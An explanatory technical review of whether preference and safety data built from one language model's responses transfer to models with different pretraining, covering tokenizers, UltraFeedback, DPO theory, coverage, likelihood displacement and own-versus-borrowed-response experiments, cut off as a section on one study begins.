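# Reusing Preference and Safety Data Across Different Pretrained Language Models

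## Alignment data and what differs between two language models

Developers build a language model in two phases. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus. The resulting base model can continue almost any document but does not reliably answer a question or decline a dangerous request. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, using a far smaller set of examples of good and bad answers. These examples include preference data, which compares answers by quality, and safety data, which shows when to refuse and how to answer a risky request safely. Anyone can copy this plain-text data, so developers regularly take a dataset that another group made with one set of language models and use it to train models with quite different pretraining. The borrowed data sometimes improves the new model and sometimes has no effect or does harm,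 and researchers do not fully agree on why.

### Pretraining, tokens and preference pairs

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), an early paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes pretraining models of up to 52 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens of text, mostly web pages and internet books, with about 10% Python code. Parameters, also called weights, are the adjustable numbers inside a model. A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes, often a word or part of a word. The tokenizer is the fixed routine that cuts text into tokens.

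Model families tend to have their own tokenizers. *SimpleOPD* (2026) compares three current ones. Qwen models and GLM-4.7-Flash both use byte-pair encoding, which merges frequent character sequences into single tokens, but their vocabularies differ. Google's Gemma uses another system, SentencePiece, and splits text quite differently. *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (2025) gives an example of why this can matter. Llama 3's tokenizer splits "111+11=12" into 111, +, 11, = and 12. A model whose tokenizer splits numbers into single digits would write the final 12 in two steps. Llama 3 writes 12 as one token, so it has no counterpart to the second step, writing a 2 after a 1. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) distinguishes two problems that arise when tokenizers differ: the two models choose from different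 vocabularies, and the tenth token of a text may end at a different place for each.

Tokenizer differences are a serious problem for methods that copy one model's token-by-token probabilities into another, but they do not prevent the reuse of preference data. A preference dataset stores text, which the receiving model's tokenizer splits into its own tokens. Nathan Lambert notes in *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training that it is unusual for a post-training method to need a shared tokenizer.

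Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate given responses token by token. A preference pair instead contains a prompt and two responses, one labelled better (the chosen response) and one labelled worse (the rejected one). Comparisons are useful because, as Lambert argues in *Lecture 8*, people and models can often tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one.

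One prompt in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, reads "could you answer questions as if you are Shrek". The answer from Vicuna-33B, an open model from the LLaMA series, was a polite offer to take questions as the green ogre. The answer from Google's Bard was "Ogre." OpenAI's GPT-4, the grader, gave Vicuna's answer 5 out of 5 and Bard's 1, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *UltraFeedback* page. The two answers make a preference pair, with Vicuna's as the chosen response and Bard's as the rejected one. "Chosen" means only that a response is better than the alternative, and someone could write a better Shrek impression than Vicuna's.

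Developers use such pairs in two main ways. The first is to train a reward model, a language model that learns from many pairs to give a response a single score, so that the gap between two scores predicts which response a judge would prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy, which is the model in training viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting point. The second way, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses no separate reward model (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). DPO raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen reference copy of the model.

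When a developer runs DPO on the Shrek pair with a Qwen model, training raises the probability of Vicuna's sentence relative to Bard's single word. Qwen generated neither response, and it may give both so little probability that training barely changes how it would answer. This difference between the responses in a dataset and those the model would itself produce is called distribution mismatch, and it is the source of most concern about borrowed pairs. If the pairs are instead used to train a reward model, the policy learns from its own responses, and the mismatch arises when the reward model scores them.

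### How UltraFeedback was made

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback* to give open-source developers a large preference dataset without using human labellers. They gathered 63,967 prompts from six public sources. TruthfulQA and FalseQA supplied questions that test truthfulness, Evol-Instruct and UltraChat supplied 10,000 instructions each, ShareGPT supplied 20,000, and the rest came from FLAN, a collection of language tasks. They did not deliberately add safety-oriented conversations, which matters to anyone who hopes to use the dataset to train a model to behave safely.

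For each prompt they drew four models at random from a pool of 17:

- Commercial models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Bard.
- LLaMA series: UltraLM (13B and 65B), WizardLM (7B, 13B and 70B), Vicuna-33B, Llama 2 Chat (7B, 13B and 70B) and Alpaca-7B.
- Other open models: MPT-30B-Chat, Falcon-40B-Instruct, StarChat and Pythia-12B.

The pool deliberately included both strong and weak models from the same series, so that one writing style would not always coincide with high quality. Each model's instructions also included a randomly drawn principle, to vary the answers further.

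The result was 255,864 responses averaging 305 tokens each, or about 78 million tokens in total. This is about one five-thousandth of the text that Askell and colleagues used for pretraining. GPT-4 then scored the four responses to each prompt side by side, rating each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written reason. To turn such ratings into pairs, developers commonly take the highest-rated response as chosen and draw the rejected one at random from the rest.

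The pool varies widely in quality, with mean scores on the Stanford page ranging from 4.50 for GPT-4 down to 2.60 for Falcon-40B-Instruct and Pythia-12B. GPT-4's top score may be inflated because GPT-4 was also the grader, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that language-model judges favor outputs resembling their own. Still, GPT-4 did reasonably well as a substitute for human judges. On 400 pairs from UltraFeedback and three other test sets, it agreed with individual human judges 59.7% of the time, while the three humans agreed with one another 55–58% of the time. Guessing would give 33% agreement because ties counted as an option.

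### Three meanings of "off-policy"

On-policy data consists of responses sampled from the model in training or from a very recent checkpoint of it (a saved copy of its weights from during training). Off-policy data is everything else. The definition of on-policy varies. In reinforcement learning, the strict sense requires each update to use data from the most recent version of the policy. Lambert's chapter on preference data in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a looser usage that counts anything from "the current family of models" as on-policy. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats any fixed dataset as off-policy, regardless of who wrote it. Lambert's chapter on DPO attributes the method's lower ceiling to training on responses from "previous or other models", without distinguishing between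 the two.

Previous models and other models are very different sources of alignment data. An older checkpoint of the same model shares nearly everything with the current one. A sibling has the same pretraining but different post-training, as Llama 2 Chat does for someone post-training the Llama 2 base model again. A model from another family may share nothing. Only data from another family, called cross-model data from here on, is evidence about whether alignment data transfers between models with different pretraining.

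| What can differ | Older checkpoint | Sibling with the same pretraining | Model of another family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining corpus | Same | Same | Different |
| Initial weights (where post-training starts) | Same | Same, unless the sizes differ | Different |
| Tokenizer | Same | Same | Usually different |
| Size | Same | Same or different | Same or different |
| Amount of post-training | Less | Same or different | Same or different |

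UltraFeedback falls into more than one of these columns. For a developer training a Llama 2 model, the Llama 2 Chat responses come from the same family and Bard's from another. For a developer training a Qwen model, every response comes from another family. The share of responses from other families therefore depends on the model being trained, and a study that describes its data only as "off-policy" omits this information.

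A fair test of transfer across pretraining would hold size and the amount of post-training fixed. Two base models of equal size from different families would receive the same SFT and generate responses to the same prompts, and one judge would label both sets. Each model would then be trained on its own pairs and, separately, on the other's. If each does better when trained on its own pairs, pretraining is a plausible cause. If both do better when trained on one model's pairs, that model probably produced better pairs, and pretraining explains little of the difference.

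Few comparisons come close to isolating the effect of pretraining. Sun and colleagues chose Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Zephyr after SFT only, and the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 for their size and training stage. The three models also differ in pretraining, so a difference in how they respond to borrowed data could come from any of these three factors. Research on tokenizers had the same problem. *TokSuite* (2025) addressed it by training 14 models with identical initialization, architecture and data that differed only in their tokenizer.

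### Prompts, responses and labels

A developer can reuse parts of a preference dataset separately, and reusing only the prompts takes the least from it. Cui and colleagues, who created UltraFeedback, trained UltraLM-13B by reinforcement learning on the dataset's prompts. They sampled 512 new responses in each of 80 rounds, so the policy learned only from text it had written. GPT-4's judgments still influenced the policy indirectly, through a reward model trained on them.

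Responses written by another model carry its wording, knowledge and habits, and they are the source of the mismatch in DPO. Sun and colleagues kept UltraFeedback's prompts and responses but replaced GPT-4's labels with new ones from PairRM, a small preference model, so that the same model labeled both their borrowed and their on-policy data. Otherwise, a comparison of the two datasets could not separate the effect of which model wrote the responses from the effect of which model labeled them.

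Labels carry values too, though they look like the most neutral part of a preference dataset. *Helpful or Safe?* reports a re-scoring of 500 random UltraFeedback pairs with three independent scorers. Two general-purpose reward models reproduced the chosen-over-rejected order in 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, while a scorer trained for safety agreed in only 45.2%. The evidence is limited to one safety scorer and 500 pairs, and 45% is closer to chance than to a reversal. Still, it suggests that these labels convey a view of helpfulness and almost no guidance on safety, however the model that learns from them was pretrained.

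Each preference label applies to a particular pair of responses, so a developer who replaces the responses needs a judge or a reward model to label the new ones.

### Why developers borrow

The obvious reason to reuse preference data is its cost. Askell and colleagues noted in 2021 that high-quality human feedback may be expensive. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs $1 to $10 or more, while one from a model costs less than a cent. At those rates, one human comparison for each of UltraFeedback's prompts would cost roughly $64,000 to $640,000, and one model comparison for each would cost less than $640 in total. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000 and says many new teams skip human data and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead.

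Cheap AI labels made public datasets like UltraFeedback possible, but they also let a developer sample responses from its own model and have them graded for very little money. So cost is a strong reason to reuse human labels, but less of a reason to reuse another model's responses.

The better reason to reuse responses is that a model early in post-training writes poor ones. If both candidates for a prompt are bad, the label can only mark the less bad one. In Sun and colleagues' first round of training, Zephyr's length-controlled win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark rose 12.7 points with UltraFeedback's responses and 5.6 points with its own. This win rate is the share of comparisons a model wins, corrected for the judge's preference for long answers. Recent open models also reuse responses. Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, both from 2025, trained on pairs written by two Qwen 3 models.

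The standard DPO recipe from Rafailov and colleagues samples both responses from the reference model, but they expected that developers would prefer to reuse public datasets. When the model that generated the data is unavailable, they advise running SFT on the chosen responses before DPO to bring the reference model closer to the data. This reduces the mismatch between the reference model and the data, but it cannot give the receiving model the same pretraining as the model that generated the data.

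Lambert's textbook describes an unsettled dispute about how much it matters which model wrote the responses in preference data. Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe from 2024, concluded that some of the responses should come from the model being trained. Work on Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 supports the view that the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected responses, called the quality delta, matters more than who wrote them. Lambert argues that the dispute hardly arises for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) because SFT starts from a base model and does not contrast two responses.

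Deciding whether preference and safety data can be reused across models requires evidence on whether a model gains from preference pairs built from another model's responses, and whether it would gain more from pairs built from its own. Where borrowed data works less well, the cause might be a difference in pretraining, but it might equally be the model's stage of post-training or the quality of the responses. Reward models and safety training need separate answers, because a reward model or a refusal may not transfer the way a good essay does. It also matters whether a model can pick up traits of the model that wrote the responses, even when no prompt mentions those traits and no judge scored them.

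## Theory: what response pairs written by another model can teach

A preference pair from another model contains two responses written by that model and a judgment about which is better. The theory of preference training explains how a model that would have written neither response can learn from that judgment, and what can go wrong.

### From a reward to the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the objective that reinforcement learning on preferences already used:

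$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the dataset $D$, $y$ is a response, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The policy $\pi$ gives the response a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$, and the reward $r(x,y)$ scores how good the response is. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually the model after SFT. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses that the policy itself writes. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they move apart. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and DPO users commonly choose 0.1 or less.

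The policy that maximizes this objective has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

$Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ over every possible response, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model gives a good answer probability 0.2 and a poor one 0.8, with rewards of 2 and 0 and $\beta$ at 1. The optimum multiplies the good answer's weight by $e^2$, about 7.4, and leaves the poor answer's weight unchanged. Dividing by $Z(x)$ then gives the good answer probability 0.65 and the poor one 0.35.

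Nobody observes the reward directly, only comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model connects the two by assuming that a judge prefers response $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. A reward gap of 0 means an even chance, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Solving the closed form for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))+\beta\log Z(x)$. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel when one reward is subtracted from the other, and the DPO loss follows:

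$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_w-\beta\log\rho_l\big)\big]$$

Here $\rho_w$ is the probability that the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, gives the chosen response $y_w$, divided by the probability that the reference gives it. $\rho_l$ is the same ratio for the rejected response $y_l$, and the average is over the pairs in the dataset. The formula has no term for the model that wrote the responses, so that model matters only through which pairs end up in the dataset.

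The closed form also shows that DPO's optimum reweights what the receiving model already writes rather than imitating the preferred answers. Suppose a borrowed answer has log-probability −400 under the reference and the model's own answer has −100. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the borrowed answer would need a reward 30 points higher to become equally likely. Under Bradley–Terry, a gap of 30 means that a judge would prefer the model's own answer about once in ten trillion comparisons. So if borrowed pairs help, they do so mostly by changing the probability of other responses that the model might plausibly write and that resemble the good answers in the data.

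### Why authorship drops out in the ideal case

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, treat the possible responses to one prompt as a numbered list. Let $\mu_j$ be the probability that the data source writes response $j$, $P_{ij}$ the true probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$, and $\theta_i$ the score that the trained policy implicitly gives response $i$. With unlimited data, DPO settles where, for every response $i$,

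$$\sum_j \mu_j\,\big(P_{ij}-\sigma(\theta_i-\theta_j)\big)=0$$

If the Bradley–Terry model holds, setting each score to the true reward makes every bracket zero. The weights $\mu_j$ then have no effect, so a dataset written by Bard and one written by a Qwen model lead to the same policy.

Training on response pairs written by another model can reach the optimal policy only if a single reward function explains all the preferences, the source of the data gives every possible response a nonzero probability, the dataset is unlimited, and the policy is flexible enough to represent the optimum. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) write in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that the various training methods share one optimum in theory, but reaching it would take full coverage of possible responses and infinite computation. Neither is available in practice,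 and UltraFeedback, for example, has only four responses per prompt.

### Coverage

Coverage measures how well a data source represents what a good policy would write. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) say that a source $\mu$ covers a policy $\pi$ with constant $C$ if $\pi(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x)$ is at most $C$ for every prompt $x$ and response $y$, so a lower $C$ means better coverage. If a good policy writes some answer once in 10 attempts and the source writes it once in 10,000, then $C$ is at least 1,000.

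Song and colleagues proved that DPO needs global coverage, meaning a bounded ratio for every possible policy. In their counterexample, the reference policy writes each of two responses half the time and never writes a third. Suppose the first two both have a reward of zero, so the best policy is the reference itself. Training on a finite dataset is never exact, so suppose it leaves the implied reward of both responses too low by 0.01, with $\beta$ at 0.1. Each probability becomes $0.5\,e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.45. They add up to 0.905, and the remaining 0.095 goes to the third response, which appeared in no pair. Since the reference never writes that response, the KL divergence is infinite and the objective falls to minus infinity, even though the error on the data was tiny. A real language model gives every string some probability, so the divergence stays finite, but $C$ can still be extremely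 large.

Reinforcement learning with a separate reward model needs less coverage. It computes the KL penalty on responses that the policy generates during training, so the penalty rises if the policy starts generating the third response. Song and colleagues show that if the reward model's outputs never exceed some size $R'$, the divergence stays below $2R'/\beta$, so coverage matters only for policies within that distance of the reference. If the reward model's scores are unbounded, the guarantee no longer holds and the same counterexample applies.

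They also tried a fix called HyPO, which keeps the DPO loss on fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on unlabelled responses from the model in training. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on UltraFeedback, DPO raised its length-controlled win rate from 26.0% to 28.4%, and HyPO raised it to 30.7%. On MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO kept it at 8.09. The gains are modest, and they trained only the last four layers of the network. Still, both runs used the same borrowed labels, so those labels did not cause DPO's drop on MT-Bench.

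Tajwar and colleagues had reached a related view slightly earlier, mainly through experiments. They found that supervised training on a fixed dataset can work well when the reference policy already writes the best responses often. If it rarely writes them, sampling from the current policy helps, and so does a loss that lowers the probability of rejected responses, as DPO's does. The new samples helped even though the reward model scoring them had been trained on the same fixed pairs. So part of the benefit comes from which responses the policy is trained on, without any new information from a judge.

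### How coverage changes during training

The early theory treated coverage as a fixed property of a dataset. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) studied how it changes between rounds of training. In their setting, a model writes a batch of pairs, a judge labels them, DPO updates the model, and the updated model writes the next batch. If the first batch is large enough, the update moves the model closer to the target. The model then writes more of the responses that matter, so the second batch is more informative than the first, and so on.

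On-policy learning can require far fewer pairs than learning from a fixed dataset. Let $\varepsilon$ be the error that a developer will accept and $R$ a bound on how far the target's parameters lie from the starting point. Leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, learning from a fixed dataset takes about $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs, while the on-policy loop takes the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\ln(R/\varepsilon)$. With $C=1{,}000$, $R=7$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the fixed dataset needs 100,000 pairs and the on-policy loop needs about 4,900. Both learners need roughly $C$ pairs before they learn anything useful. After that, poor coverage still increases the number of pairs the fixed-dataset learner needs for each further gain in precision, but it mostly stops affecting the on-policy learner.

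The proof rests on assumptions of differing strength:

- **Bradley–Terry preferences.** If they fail, no single reward explains the labels, and the target policy that the proof converges to is no longer well defined.
- **A linear policy family that contains the target.** Log-probabilities must shift linearly with a fixed set of features. If the target lies outside the family, an error remains that more data cannot remove.
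- **A varied target.** The target policy's responses must differ along every feature. Where they do not, the main bound breaks down, though a specially designed sampler can get around this.
- **Regular growth of $C$ with distance from the target.** If this fails, a smoother upper bound can take the place of $C$, and the result survives in a weaker form.
- **A judge whose labels follow the true preferences.** With a biased judge, the model converges to the judge's preferences.

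No language model satisfies the linear assumption exactly, so the rates are more useful for explaining the mechanism than for predicting how many pairs to buy.

For borrowed data, a remark beside the lower bound in Kim and colleagues' paper matters more than the rates. The bound for fixed datasets assumes that the starting policy wrote the response pairs. If a different language model wrote them, Kim and colleagues say, that model's coverage of the target should replace the starting policy's. Its coverage can be better or worse. A model fresh from SFT may almost never write an excellent answer, while a pool that includes GPT-4's responses contains many. Better coverage is therefore one possible explanation for why Zephyr, in Sun and colleagues' first round, gained more than twice as much from UltraFeedback's responses as from its own. But the same pool may give poor coverage for a model that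 already writes excellent answers in its own style.

Kim and colleagues also describe a sampler that draws half its data from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution designed to vary every feature. It converges in two rounds and removes the dependence on $C$. So even in a theory that favors on-policy data, a well-chosen outside source can work better than the model's own samples. But the design is theoretical and requires knowing the features, and responses from another company's chatbot are unlikely to approximate it by chance.

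### When preferences do not fit one scale

Chen and colleagues study what happens without the Bradley–Terry assumption. Their main case is identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO whose optimum is easier to write down. Apart from regularization toward the reference model, IPO ranks each response by its average chance of beating a response from the data source.

Suppose judges prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and C to A 70% of the time. This cycle can arise when A is more accurate, B is friendlier, C is shorter, and different judges care about different things. If the data source writes B 80% of the time and the others 10% each, the average chance of beating a response from the source is 0.64 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.36 for C, so training favors A. If the source writes C 80% of the time instead, B has the highest chance, at 0.64, and A falls to 0.36. The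 winner changes because the source writes a different mix of responses, even though the judges' preferences stay the same. Chen and colleagues find that DPO's optimum depends on the source in a similar way.

It is hard to say how often this matters. Chen and colleagues built preference tables from HelpSteer, an Nvidia dataset in which people scored responses on several attributes, and found 118 cyclic cases and 4,924 "strongly transitive" ones. In a strongly transitive case, the responses have a clear order, and preferences are stronger between responses that are further apart in it. IPO keeps the order in these cases, whatever the source of the responses. The count probably overstates how common cycles are, because the researchers picked a random attribute for each comparison, which makes inconsistent preferences more likely. So on most prompts, the source would not change which response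 wins.

Under some further conditions, a source that writes more of the top-ranked responses can still make the trained policy more concentrated on them. This calls for caution with on-policy data, since a model that repeatedly trains on its own samples feeds its preferences back into its training data. In simulations on the HelpSteer tables, heavy use of the current policy as both data source and reference drove the policy toward a single response, or made it oscillate where preferences were cyclic. The simulations used tables of four responses rather than language models, but loops of this kind are common practice. Mixing in data from a fixed outside source weakens the feedback but does not by itself rule out collapse.

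### The chosen responses set the target

A different route to DPO's optimum avoids Bradley–Terry altogether. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, write $\pi_w$ for the distribution of chosen responses in the dataset and $\pi_l$ for that of rejected ones. If the two are drawn independently, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

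If $\beta$ is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference policy, $\pi_l$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancel and the optimum is simply $\pi_w$. The trained model then writes as well as the chosen responses and no better. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen responses sets the ceiling, while the rejected ones matter less once they differ enough to give a signal, and their experiments point the same way. (The delta-learning theorem, which concerns pairs of weak responses, gives the gap within a pair a larger role.)

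Any habit that is equally common in chosen and rejected responses cancels out of the ratio. If 30% of both open with a compliment, DPO's optimum does not add compliments. If 30% of the chosen and 20% of the rejected do, the ratio is 1.5, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the formula raises it to the tenth power, giving a factor of about 58. Actual training stops long before that optimum, but it pushes in the same direction. UltraFeedback includes strong and weak models from the same series, which helps a family's mannerisms cancel. GPT-4's mannerisms are less likely to cancel because its high scores put its responses on the chosen side more often.

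The formula assumes that the two responses in a pair are independent. In UltraFeedback, the chosen response is selected because it was rated above the others for the same prompt, so the two responses are not independent and the formula is only an approximation.

Pan and colleagues also analyze a popular setup in which a stronger model or a person supplies the chosen response and the model in training supplies the rejected one. For small $\beta$, the gradient of the DPO loss nearly equals that of SFT on the chosen responses plus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Pairing GPT-4's answers with a small model's own answers is therefore close to training the small model to imitate GPT-4, including its style, which no longer cancels out between the two responses.

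### Likelihood displacement

The DPO loss depends on the gap between two log-ratios, so it can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses both start at log-probability −100, and training moves them to −110 and −130, while the frozen reference stays at −100 for both. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the term inside $\sigma$ rises from 0 to $0.1\times(-10)-0.1\times(-30)=2$, and the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.127. Although the loss fell, the model is now about 22,000 times less likely to write the response that the judge preferred.

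Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. Whether it does harm depends on where the lost probability goes, and the theories differ on this. Pan and colleagues prove that DPO leaves the probability of a response unchanged if the data source never writes it. Their proof treats each response as a separate entry in a table, but in a neural network all responses share parameters. Song and colleagues give an example with shared parameters. Three responses start at probability one third each, and the second's features lie halfway between those of the first and the third. If training on the first two puts the second above the first by one unit of log-probability, it also puts the third above the second by one unit. The probabilities become 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The chosen response has lost probability to the third, which was in no training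 pair, and a developer would want this if the third really is the best.

Training on preference pairs can also make the preferred response less likely. Razin and colleagues trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to a low of 0.03, averaged over ten runs, though much of the lost probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes". When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose. "No" and "Never" mean nearly the same thing, so lowering the probability of one also lowers that of the other, and the remaining difference between them can point in an unrelated or even opposite direction.

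For longer responses, they attribute the fall in the chosen response's probability to similarity in the model's hidden embeddings, the lists of numbers with which it represents the text so far. Their measure, the CHES score, is calculated by summing the embeddings over each response, taking the inner product of the two sums, and subtracting the squared length of the chosen response's sum. A high score means that the model represents the two responses as similar. On UltraFeedback, training on the 512 pairs with the highest scores sharply lowered the probability of chosen responses, while training on the 512 with the lowest scores raised it. Overlap in wording did not predict the effect. Since the score depends on the embeddings of the model being trained, a pair that is harmless for a Llama model may be harmful for a Gemma model, and a dataset filtered for one would need to be filtered again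 for the other.

The most worrying results come from a safety experiment by Razin and colleagues. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT each write two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts, then used DPO to train each model on its own (on-policy) pairs to prefer refusals. Refusal rates fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma. For over 70% of prompts both responses were refusals, so most pairs taught the model to prefer one refusal to another. When the researchers instead used pairs from a variety of other models, labelled by people, the chosen responses became more probable and refusals did not drop. This is evidence against a simple rule that a model's own responses are safer to train on. However, the use of other models' responses may not be what prevented the drop, since keeping only the 5% of on-policy pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores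 also prevented it.

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, argue that responses the model would rarely write make displacement worse. They differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the two probabilities and find that the gradient on the rejected response is $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)/\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$ times the gradient on the chosen one. If the chosen response is 100 times as likely, the gradient on the rejected one is 100 times as large. As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, training does almost nothing but suppress it, and the chosen response also becomes less likely because the two share words and patterns. A rejected response borrowed from another model starts with a probability near zero, so this phase comes sooner.

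The derivation by Rafailov and colleagues shows that the two gradients have equal weight in terms of log-probabilities, which networks actually work with, so the argument is weaker than it looks. The softmax function, which turns a model's raw token scores into probabilities, gives a better reason for the same concern. When gradient descent lowers one token's log-probability, it raises the other tokens' scores, each in proportion to its current probability. If the model would never have picked the rejected token, nearly all of that increase goes to the tokens it was already most likely to write. Training a model to reject another model's odd phrasing therefore tends to strengthen its own existing habits, good or bad.

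Yan and colleagues tested their account on mathematics with two Baichuan2 models. The outside chosen responses were the dataset's standard solutions, and the outside rejected responses came from Qwen1.5-7B. GPT-4 graded the answers, and the table gives the percentage that received full marks.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Baichuan2-13B | Baichuan2-33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | Before DPO | 32.2 | 44.5 |
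| Own | Own | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Outside | Own | 32.9 | 44.2 |
| Own | Outside | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| Outside | Outside | 26.8 | 46.6 |

The 13B model's results fit the theory, and rejected responses from outside sources harmed it most. The 33B model did nearly as well when trained on pairs written entirely by others as on its own. The outside responses also differed from the model's own in quality and format, and half of them were not written by a language model, so the experiment cannot show that a difference in pretraining caused the 13B result.

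Under the two accounts, a model's own pairs are risky when the two responses are nearly the same, and borrowed pairs are risky when the receiving model assigns them very low probability. Some methods reweight pairs by how likely the receiving model is to write them, which addresses only the second risk.

### Tokenizers

Preference pairs can be reused with a different tokenizer because the DPO loss depends on the log-probability of each whole response. The receiving model computes this by adding up the log-probabilities of its own tokens. DPO compares the result with that of a frozen copy of the same model, which has the same tokenizer, and needs no probabilities from the model that wrote the response.

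Other stored material does not carry over. Some developers save the reference policy's log-probabilities to avoid computing them again, but these are useless to any other model. Scores attached to individual tokens no longer line up when another tokenizer splits the text differently. Each model family also has its own chat template, with markers for where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. If a dataset includes these markers in its text, another family's tokenizer may treat them as ordinary characters, and the model may learn to write them in its answers. Developers avoid this by storing plain messages labelled by speaker and applying the receiving model's template. A response that fits within 1,024 tokens for one model may exceed that limit for another and have its ending cut off.

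Differences in tokenization have a subtler effect on losses that divide by length. SimPO, a variant of DPO, uses the average log-probability per token instead of the total. Suppose two models both give a chosen response a total log-probability of −40, but it is 20 tokens long for the first and 25 for the second. The standard DPO loss uses −40 for both models, while a length-normalized loss uses −2.0 for the first and −1.6 for the second. If the rejected response averages −1.8 for both, the first model appears to rank the pair wrongly and the second correctly, although they agree on the total probability of the chosen response. If the token count of every response grew by the same proportion, this would only rescale the loss, much like a change in $\beta$, but token counts for numbers, code and less common languages do not grow in proportion to those for plain English.

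In distillation, a student model copies a teacher's token probabilities, so it needs a workaround when the two models split text into different tokens. One method is to compare the models only where their token boundaries coincide. In the "111+11=12" example, a digit-by-digit student adds its two log-probabilities for the final 12, then compares the sum with Llama 3's log-probability for 12 as a single token. Another method is to compare probabilities for bytes, the units in which all text is stored. Adding the probabilities of every token that begins with a "1" gives the probability that the next character is a 1, whichever vocabulary the model uses. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* is named after this kind of sum.

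Little is known about whether tokenizers affect how well borrowed pairs work, because comparisons across model families change many other things at the same time. The 14 TokSuite models differ only in tokenizer, so researchers could test this directly by giving each model the same SFT and the same preference pairs, then checking whether the gains differ.

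## Experiments comparing a model's own responses with other models' responses

In 2024, several groups reported that a model learns more from preference pairs when it writes the responses itself during training. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, found that human raters preferred models trained this way over models trained on fixed datasets about 66% of the time, but a language model labelled the new responses, while humans had labelled the fixed datasets. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, kept the loss function the same and found a similar advantage. Other studies compared DPO on fixed data with reinforcement learning on new samples, which changed both the algorithm and the data. Later experiments that held both the algorithm and the labeller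 fixed gave more mixed results.

### Three models and two rounds of training

Sun and colleagues varied only the source of the responses. The outside data was about 61,000 response pairs from UltraFeedback. For the on-policy data, the model being trained generated two responses to each of the same prompts. PairRM, which has only 0.4 billion parameters, labelled both kinds of pair. They trained each model with one round of DPO on each kind of data, then ran a second round on each kind from both resulting checkpoints, covering all four sequences. In the second round, the checkpoint from the first round generated the on-policy responses and served as the reference model.

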